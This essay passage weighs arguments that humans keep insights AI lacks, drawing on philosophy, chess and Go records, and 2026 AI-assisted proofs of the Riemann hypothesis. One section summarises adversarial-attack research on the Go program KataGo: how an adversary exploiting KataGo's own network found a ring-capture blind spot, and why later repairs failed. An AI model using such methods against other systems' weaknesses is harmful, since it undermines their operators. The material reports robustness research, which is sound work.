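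Even if Penrose were right about the physics, people would not have a permanent advantage. Scientists could study a process that occurs in tubulin, and engineers could try to build devices that use it. Such a device would not be a computer in today's sense, but a superintelligence could include one. The difference between brains and AI would still be one of degree, because redesigning the AI could remove it.

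### Whether machines can learn to be like people

Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a different argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that a computer could in principle think as people do, but argue that nobody could get it there by machine learning. They imagine an engineer who can draw perfect samples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that behaves suitably in new situations noticeably more often than chance.

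The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve the engineer's problem quickly could also solve another problem that is known to be hard. In that problem, one receives samples of data and must say which of two things is true, given a guarantee that one of them is: either some small program fits the data perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. Someone with a fast method for the engineer's problem could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If it beat chance, some small program must fit the data perfectly. But telling the two cases apart is at least as hard as a large family of problems, including many in timetabling and packing, for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. By this argument, there is no fast method for the engineer's problem either.

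The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that learning is hard for data in general, but human behaviour is one particular kind of data and may have structure that makes it easier to learn. Similarly, random passwords are very hard to guess, but the passwords people choose are often easier because many use their dog's name. Guerzhoy thinks the proof would be difficult to repair because that would require defining "human-like" precisely and allowing for the fact that each learning system favours some patterns over others, perhaps including the ones people produce.

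The objection seems to refute the strong reading of the theorem. Language models already give suitable replies far more often than chance, and they learned to do so largely from samples of human writing. A theorem of this type also describes how the resources needed grow as situations become more complex, so by itself it does not show that they are too great at the level of complexity people deal with.

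Even if the proof were sound, it would concern imitation, and a machine does not have to imitate people to have useful ideas, just as Deep Blue did not have to imitate Kasparov to beat him. Nor would it rule out methods other than learning from behaviour, such as copying a brain directly. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025), by a co-author of the theorem, criticises judging AI systems by how closely their output matches human data. That criticism is fair in cognitive science, which aims to explain how people think, but someone who needs a cure or a proof only has to check whether the idea works.

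### Knowledge that comes only from experience

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that some facts are accessible only from a particular point of view. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. A scientist could learn everything about the bat's brain and ears and still not know what this is like for the bat.

Frank Jackson, another philosopher, made the point more precise in 1982 with the story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something. Jackson argued that if she does, there are facts beyond the physical ones she already knew. He later gave up this conclusion.

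On this view, a machine that has never felt pain or hunger lacks some knowledge that every person has. That depends partly on whether machines can have experiences, which nobody knows. Even if they can't, it is far from clear that they would miss any insights.

Two replies to Jackson deny that Mary learns a new fact. In the ability reply, Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that she gains skills, such as recognising red by sight and imagining it. A machine can have at least the first of these skills, since a cheap camera can pick out ripe tomatoes. In the acquaintance reply, Earl Conee argued that she comes into direct contact with something she already knew all about, like a person who has studied Venice for years and finally goes there.

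Jackson's original view does not support the argument for human insight either. He held that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. If so, they could not affect what Mary says or writes, and an insight that never affects anyone's speech or actions cannot help solve a problem.

The remaining possibility is that experience carries special knowledge and also affects what people do, in which case its effects can be observed. For example, long experience of back pain might lead a nurse to notice that patients lying down can't reach the controls of a new hospital bed. The nurse can explain the problem to the designer, who can understand it without ever having had back pain. An AI might also have found the fault without that experience, by simulating the patient's reach or reading complaints about similar beds, just as people built sonar without knowing what it is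 like to be a bat.

This leaves a more modest claim, that people with bodies notice errors that an AI would not think to look for. In a related argument about differences among people, Takahashi (2026) argues in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* that an observation leads to no conclusion until someone treats it as relevant to a question, and that people differ in which observations they treat as relevant. Some are alert to bodily risk, for example, and others to fragile institutions. A varied society therefore catches errors that no single way of thinking would. Takahashi proposes an AI that translates between these outlooks, which assumes that a machine can work with what people of each outlook notice.

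The point about bodies is plausible for an AI that knows the world mainly through text. But an AI can have sensors or a robot body, and it can ask people what hurts. It would depend on human reports most for questions about experience itself, such as whether a new painkiller leaves patients feeling dull. Those reports are valuable, but they are mostly information rather than insight. An AI that could predict them from brain measurements would also need fewer.

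### Universal computers and universal explainers

Kelly accepts the Church-Turing thesis, that a general-purpose computer can do any calculation a person could do by following rules. The thesis leaves open whether everything a brain does is such a calculation. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version: a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If that is true, a computer can simulate a brain, and no human idea is beyond all computers. Nobody has proved it, and Penrose's theory of the brain, if correct, would be a counterexample. But the evidence for that theory is weak, and known physics gives little reason to expect another exception.

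In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. On this view, a superintelligence could be faster and have more memory than people, but it could not have ideas that people could never understand. People can extend their speed and memory with paper and computers.

Universality rules out a permanent human handicap, which many find reassuring. But if an AI is also a universal explainer, universality rules out a permanent human advantage too, because no human idea is forever closed to the AI. Being able to understand an idea also doesn't mean having it first. A student may follow every line of a lecture without adding anything to the subject, and people could be in that position with a superintelligence permanently.

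It is also uncertain whether universality of this kind exists. Universality in computers has an exact definition and a proof, but nobody has given a comparable definition of explanation, or shown that human brains have crossed the threshold and chimpanzee brains have not.

Limits of time and memory matter even between universal machines. A person with enough pencils and paper can carry out any computer program by hand, but at one step a second, a billion steps would take nearly 32 years. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need 55 years to finish a million-page explanation, and would have forgotten the start long before the end. What someone could do in principle may therefore be a poor guide to what they will ever contribute. The same is true of an AI, which might miss a human idea because finding it would take too much computation. Universality removes the "never" from premise 4 but does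 not rule out this practical limit.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram explains why size could still make a large difference. He holds that all computing systems above a low threshold are equally sophisticated in general. But many processes are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. These processes contain "pockets" of regularity that allow shortcuts, and brains survive by finding them. Someone catching a ball, for instance, does not have to work out the motion of every air molecule.

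People package many of their shortcuts as concepts, and Wolfram notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. Neural networks can already contain millions of internal clusters that work somewhat like concepts. Human languages have no words for most of these clusters, though it isn't clear how many would be useful outside the network. Adults can keep only about five to seven items in working memory at once. A larger brain might hold far more concepts together and see connections among them that no human could keep in mind.

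Wolfram says that an irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets of regularity, so no finite mind will find them all, and a smaller mind, such as a person's, could find one that a larger mind has missed. But the larger mind searches more of them at once and could find that pocket later. Wolfram also thinks that the core abilities of brains and neural networks almost certainly depend little on the details of how they are built, and more on their size and on having learned from the same world. If he is right, a large enough network would tend to find the shortcuts that people find, along with many others.

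## Chess and Go since machines overtook people

Chess and Go offer the longest record of people working alongside machines that outplay them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016. If a weaker but different thinker can keep contributing, there should be some sign of it in chess and Go.

### Teams of people and chess programs

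In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in León, Spain. Both players could consult a computer during the games. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, each used a program to explore where the moves he was considering might lead. A timeline in Chess for All Ages' *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists more events of this kind in León until 2002.

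A series of online "freestyle" chess tournaments that let people use computers without restriction began in 2005. About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the first qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and grandmasters joined for the main event. Two amateurs using three computers won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated about 2500 or higher.

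The two amateurs' advantage probably came from how they used the programs, such as choosing which moves to examine more deeply and deciding what to do when the programs disagreed. They are unlikely to have understood the positions better than their opponents. Their handling of the programs was a real contribution, but it was closer to good management than to chess insight, and programmers could automate much of it.

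In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan later tested whether such teams played better than computers alone. He used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone in the same years. Ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, the teams took 42 of the top 50 places, compared with about 25 if the two groups had been equally good. Ranked by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

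Each measure has a bias. A team that compares several programs tends to pick moves the programs agree on, which helps it match Stockfish's choices. But the computers' best results for average error came mainly from matches with more thinking time than the teams had. So it was unclear how much people were adding, even when freestyle chess was most popular.

The freestyle series ended in 2008, so later evidence must come from correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move and may use engines (chess-playing programs). Before engines were strong, the best players won by wide margins. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a veteran player recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and that he won a North American event himself with nine more as late as 1996. In August 2026, Tani reported to the International Correspondence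 Chess Federation that 54% of the games in its 34th world championship final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026).

The draws don't show that people now add nothing, because if both engines are good enough never to lose, the game will be a draw whether or not the humans help. Some correspondence players think they still contribute, especially in the opening, where an engine can't look far enough ahead to see how a plan turns out. The finalists also had to outscore other engine users to qualify, but faster computers or more patience could explain that as well as better ideas could.

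A proper test would match a person with an engine against the same engine alone, on equal hardware and from lopsided openings that give one side a real chance of winning. The federation's tournaments can't provide this comparison because every entrant is a person. The chess record therefore supports, at most, the claim that people could still add something to engines in 2005. Whether they still can in 2026 is unknown, but any contribution is too small to show in the results of the championship final.

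### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In Go, people can still beat programs far above human level by using a trick that another machine found. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search explores what might follow. How well it plays depends largely on how much it searches before each move, counted in "visits". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo at 4,096 visits was already much stronger than the best human players.

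They then trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. This allowed the adversary to look for KataGo's mistakes instead of learning to play Go well.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. This worked mainly when KataGo did no searching, and a simple rule stopped it. The second led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. This second adversary lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

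Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the same trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

A rating describes average results against ordinary opponents, so it can hide positions in which the stronger player plays hopelessly. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the usual formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 1,600, but the formula doesn't account for such positions.

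A machine found the weakness in KataGo and a person then learned to exploit it, though this is sometimes told as a story of human ingenuity. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had studied with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Training the program that found it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

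Even amateurs can easily learn to see when a ring of stones is in danger, so human judgement was better than KataGo's in these positions all along. This meets the condition for a weaker partner to help, which is being skilled where the stronger one is weak. It also supports premise 2, that different ways of thinking lead to different ideas. But it counts against premise 4, because people learned where they had an advantage only after another machine had found it.

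### Attempts to repair the programs

The weakness has been hard to remove. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the trap.

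Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- **More practice with the trap.** They trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo, which had practised on many more ring positions. One won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Another found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, which kept giving away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games at 512 visits.
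- **An arms race.** They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of its games against the last defender at 65,536 visits.
- **A different architecture.** They replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It fell for the same kind of trap.

The repairs made attacks harder, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the arms-race defender, still beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical. The newest version tested is from May 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since, so it may be less vulnerable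 now.

Since changing the architecture did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that only plays against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. If they are right, more varied training could remove the difference between people and KataGo, so the difference is one of degree. Still, these attempts show that a weakness can survive for well over a year after the program's developers identify it.

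People have also had some success without the trap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that the head start was worth about 17 points, and that Shin had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns. Shin planned to settle large areas of the board early, avoid fights and protect his lead.

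That plan did not require ideas that KataGo lacked. Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo therefore gained about seven points on him even in the more comfortable of his two wins. The match suggests that, under these time limits, the gap between the best human and KataGo is smaller than many players expected.

### Learning from the machines

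The strongest Go programs stopped needing human knowledge in 2017. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had just defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying after his defeat that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

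People can grasp at least some of the machines' ideas, since players have learned from them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions, as judged by a superhuman program, became significantly better after such programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these became associated with better play.

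A natural experiment makes it less likely that other changes in the same years caused the improvement. Some Korean players were doing military service when the new programs came out and could not use them. *Computers and chess masters* reports that these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Younger players in general gained much more than older ones.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, describes the disruption that superhuman programs caused to Go openings as modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded games. Openings were most varied in the early 1980s, and their variety began to decline before programs became superhuman.

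Copying a machine's move is also easier than understanding it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether leading chess players could learn the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program that taught itself, turns each chess position into a long list of numbers inside its network. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that were stronger in the line of play AlphaZero chose than in the worse lines it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

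They then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new to people. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They judged whether a concept was new to people by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games.

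Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
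| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the enemy king's shelter, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. Each step was familiar to experts, but the combination went against their usual principles. One grandmaster called an idea of this kind useful but "not natural".

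Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group took the second test without the lesson, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The filter also kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from a few examples. Many of the rejected candidates were probably already familiar or useful in only one position, but some may have been too hard to teach. The study shows that some of the machine's ideas are probably within reach of the best players, but not how many are out of reach.

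AlphaZero also shares many ideas with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports detecting many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. This fits Wolfram's expectation that large networks will tend to find the shortcuts people find. But the overlap has limits. In a different chess network, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of processing, but only 50–65% in the later ones (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025).

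Using such ideas at the board is harder than recognising them. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would own each point at the end of the game, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and areas changed together. When many change together, a player can't settle one part of the board without affecting the others.

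In professional games this measure was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. AlphaGo came too late to have started the rise, though weaker programs of the time may have. Professionals now accept positions nearly as complicated as those in games between strong programs. But their error rate climbs as the number of fights grows, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Paper and more time might in principle help a person make fewer errors, but not in a tournament game.

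A player who adopts a program's ideas gets better, but is then more likely to miss what the program misses, and so may become less useful as a second opinion. The players best able to point out KataGo's blind spots might be those who have studied with it least, although they would also be weaker in most other positions.

### How far the games generalise

Board games favour machines because the rules never change, both players can see everything, and a program can play millions of practice games and learn the result of each immediately. A doctor may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked, and nobody can repeat the same patient's case millions of times. Human experience could therefore remain useful for longer in fields like medicine, at least until an AI has a comparable source of practice.

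Once two chess engines can always hold a draw, even a brilliant human suggestion can't change the result. Research has no such limit, because solving one problem usually leads to others.

The trap in Go, by contrast, probably makes rare weaknesses look more important than they usually are. An opponent can steer the game towards the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges, but nobody chooses patients' diseases to make a diagnostic program fail. The trap is a better guide to computer security or fraud, where someone is looking for weaknesses. Even there, the attacker could use a machine to find them, as Wang and colleagues did.

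KataGo is also a much simpler opponent than a superintelligence would be. It plays only Go, and the copy that lost could not learn between games, so it could fall into the same trap hundreds of times. A superintelligence could train adversaries against itself, study its losses and change its own design. The failed repairs to KataGo are a reason to doubt that this would quickly remove every weakness, but they give no reason to think that people would be the ones to find the rest.

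## Mathematics in 2026 and what people still contributed

Mathematics gives a weaker partner a better chance to contribute than chess does, because one good idea can settle a problem and a program can check the finished proof. In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems, with widely varying amounts of help from people.

### A new bound, with encouragement

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Primes become rarer at a predictable average rate, but their actual count wobbles around the predicted one. The zeta function, which begins as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, describes the wobble. Each value of *s* where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, adds a wave to the wobble. The real part of *s* determines how fast the wave grows as one counts primes up to larger *x*.

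The hypothesis is that the real part is always ½, so all these zeros lie on one vertical line and every wave grows like √*x*. When *x* is a trillion, √*x* is a million. A zero with a real part of 0.9 would produce a wave growing like *x*^0.9, which is about 63 billion at the same point, making the primes far less regular.

Mathematicians who could not prove this for every zero tried to prove it for a share of them, and over the decades they reached 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, raised the figure to 67.2% in August. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the whole hypothesis. When its first 650 ideas failed, Sumner told it to try again, and his messages were mostly variants of "keep going". It then spent a day and a half coordinating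 about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the key ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas and found none, and the other 15 checked the arguments or helped write the paper.

Claude's proof combined two lines of human work. The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros that assumed the hypothesis was true. Four other mathematicians had recently found ways to use these techniques without that assumption. The second was a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The argument uses a quadratic form, an expression that breaks into independent parts, each positive or negative. Zeros on the line supply positive parts, and zeros off it supply negative ones.

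An inequality then uses two totals to give a lower bound on the number of positive strengths. Suppose the strengths add up to 100 and their squares add up to 150. The positive strengths alone must add up to at least 100. If there are *k* of them, their squares add up to at least 100²/*k*. This cannot exceed 150, so *k* is at least 67.

No new human insight seems to have gone into this result apart from the choice of problem. Earlier mathematicians supplied nearly all the material, but Claude could read it in their published papers, so it doesn't count as help from a human partner in August. The encouragement was help of that kind, since Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical at first about making progress, but a program could send the same messages.

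Three weeks after the announcement, Lamzouri explained the result to a general mathematical audience in a talk, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an October paper by Knausgård that raised the bound to 67.35%. People could evidently follow the idea and build on it, although Knausgård's improvement was only 0.15 percentage points.

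Few people expected a proof of the whole hypothesis to follow soon. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" to it from such approaches. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions rare enough that their share of the zeros tends to zero. The full proof came three months later and used a different approach.

### Alpöge's steering and Claude's chain

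On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version about relatives of the zeta function, which track primes in patterns such as those ending in 7. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

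The approach began in a simpler setting, with curves over finite number systems, in which counting wraps around like the hours on a clock. André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis for these curves in the early 1940s, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for some of them.

Stepanov's method finds an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting each zero as many times as its multiplicity. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3, so that zero counts twice. If the polynomial has a zero of multiplicity *M* at each of *N* solutions, then *N* × *M* cannot exceed *D*. If the degree is 1,000 and each multiplicity is 10, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

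Mathematicians find the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero by differentiating, because the slope is also zero at a repeated zero. This is hard to do with whole numbers because a number such as 7 has no slope. Alpöge likens the missing step to differentiating whole numbers.

Alpöge says he was combining "two quite different ideas" that were present in a simplified version of the problem. One appears to be Stepanov's use of multiplicity, and the other a new argument about signs, which made one of the most celebrated results of this kind very simple to prove.

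In outline, the sign argument works by calculating one quantity in two ways, which gives an equation *A* = *Bᵏ* + *R*, where *B* is the quantity to limit and *R* is a remainder whose size already has a known limit. If *A* is never positive and *Bᵏ* is never negative, then *Bᵏ* cannot be larger than the size of *R*. Taking the *k*th root makes the limit on *B* much sharper. For instance, if the estimate of *R* is 1,000 times too large and *k* is 100, the limit on *B* is only about 1.07 times too large.

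Alpöge next guided the work to a situation that resembled the toy one but involved the ordinary primes. It used automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions that encode facts about whole numbers. An operation called a theta lift turns an automorphic form with one kind of symmetry into one with another. Alpöge and Claude found that a theta lift could imitate multiplicity, and that a chain of theta lifts, each applied to the previous result, could imitate more of it.

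Claude then suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or roughly 1,000 lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments. The length makes sense in hindsight, because the multiplicity in Stepanov's method is also about the square root of the size of the number system.

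Both partners therefore had insights. Alpöge saw which simple problem to study and where to look for its counterpart, and Claude worked out how to make the counterpart work. But Alpöge's starting point was partly another AI's work. His timeline begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI that he recognised as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. He also writes that he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms the proof needed, and that he may have made strange choices that lengthened it unnecessarily.

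### Whether the proof needed Alpöge

Alpöge's account is the main evidence about who did what. It gives Claude more credit than it gives him, which makes its description of his own part more believable, although his employer also benefits from the claim that Claude did most of the work. Even an accurate account could not show what Claude would have done without him.

The August attempt comes closest to a comparison. Claude had no mathematical guidance then and failed to prove the hypothesis. But it worked before OpenAI published its October results, and it may have been a weaker model with less computing power. Any of these differences could explain the failure just as well as Alpöge's absence could.

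A better test would run the November version of Claude many times with different amounts of help. Some runs would get only the problem, some would also get OpenAI's October papers, and others would get the toy setting or the analogous situation as well. In further runs, a non-mathematician or a second AI could take Alpöge's place. Every run would have to use a copy of the model that had never seen the finished proof.

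The test would need many runs, because even if 20 attempts without help all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Even a low success rate without help would not make the steering indispensable. Suppose Claude succeeded in half its runs with Alpöge's help and in 5% without it. Fourteen runs without help would then have about a 51% chance of producing at least one proof, roughly the same as one run with help, so the help would save about 13 runs. Those extra runs might cost a lot in 2026 but very little a few years later.

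Records of the work could also show which of Alpöge's suggestions made it into the proof, how many led nowhere, and whether Claude had already proposed any of them. Companies rarely publish such records. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

Tao points to First Proof, an independent project that tests AI systems under more controlled conditions. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had never put online. At least one of four AI systems, using models available in May 2026, produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten, for tens to hundreds of dollars of computing per problem. The test shows that AI could already handle a good deal of ordinary research without new human ideas, but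 mathematicians had solved all ten problems, so none was as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge's steering is therefore only weak evidence that AI needed human insight for this problem in November 2026. It doesn't support the stronger claim that AI could never have found the same direction. Choosing a promising analogy is a skill, and Claude showed much of it when it chose the length of the chain.

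### Whether AI proves theorems differently

One of the most important AI proofs of the year used ideas that mathematicians recognised. If AI reasoned about mathematics in an alien way, its proofs might use ideas that no mathematician recognised. The proof was of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that allows zeros off the critical line, as long as all their real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. It was among 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

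Experts had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. But in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn calls the AI's proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. Within 13 days of the announcement, number theorists understood how the proof worked. The AI had combined familiar tools in a way that their inventors had missed, as Claude had done in August.

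The Riemann proof at first looked much stranger. Alpöge released it without a paper, as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The organisations behind Lean certified the proof the next day. Nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers, as *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

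Most of this bulk had little to do with how Claude reasons. The written version was about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge bet that most of it was unnecessary. He had earlier mentioned more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that figure a joke.

Other people soon began to cut the code down. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) cites a proposal from 22 November to remove 28,169 files that were thin wrappers around others and merge another 93,601 into 20,258. Together, these changes would cut the number of files by 68%. Three days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000.

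Explanations in ordinary mathematical language followed:

- **A guide.** By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with three AI systems, about the case of the zeta function. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it leaves unproved.
- **A complete written proof.** Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics, not on the code. It runs to more than 550 pages.
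- **A shorter derivation.** Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. It leaves one arithmetic bound unproved.
- **A lecture.** On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

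Within two weeks, people had turned code that nobody could read into a proof that a determined specialist can work through. They did much of this with AI help, so it is hard to say how much of the simplification came from human insight. The proof is still long, at five hundred pages, but its length is no longer a reason to think it uses a kind of reasoning that people can't follow.

The proof may still be unusually broad. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. Two of the proofs came from work with AI and three from people. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others. It also had the highest share of links that connected steps in different fields, at 29%.

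Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves, except that Claude searched across fields as well as deeply. Five proofs are too few to establish a general difference between humans and AI, and Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically from the names of files and results. But the explanation is plausible, because a model can train on the literature of every field, while a mathematician has time to master only a few.

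That would be a difference in degree, and it favours the AI. To show that people have distinctive insight, someone would need to find ideas that people reach and the AI misses. One possible example is a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician who had been working on a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If someone completes it, it will show that a person found another route to the same theorem. It would then be worth testing whether an AI could find that route too, and how many resources it would need.

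The public record is a poor guide to how often such cases occur. Companies announce the problems their systems solve, but people rarely publish lists of the problems they solved after an AI failed. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's point that the earlier successes might have come from famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss this way, because people had often named it in advance as a test.

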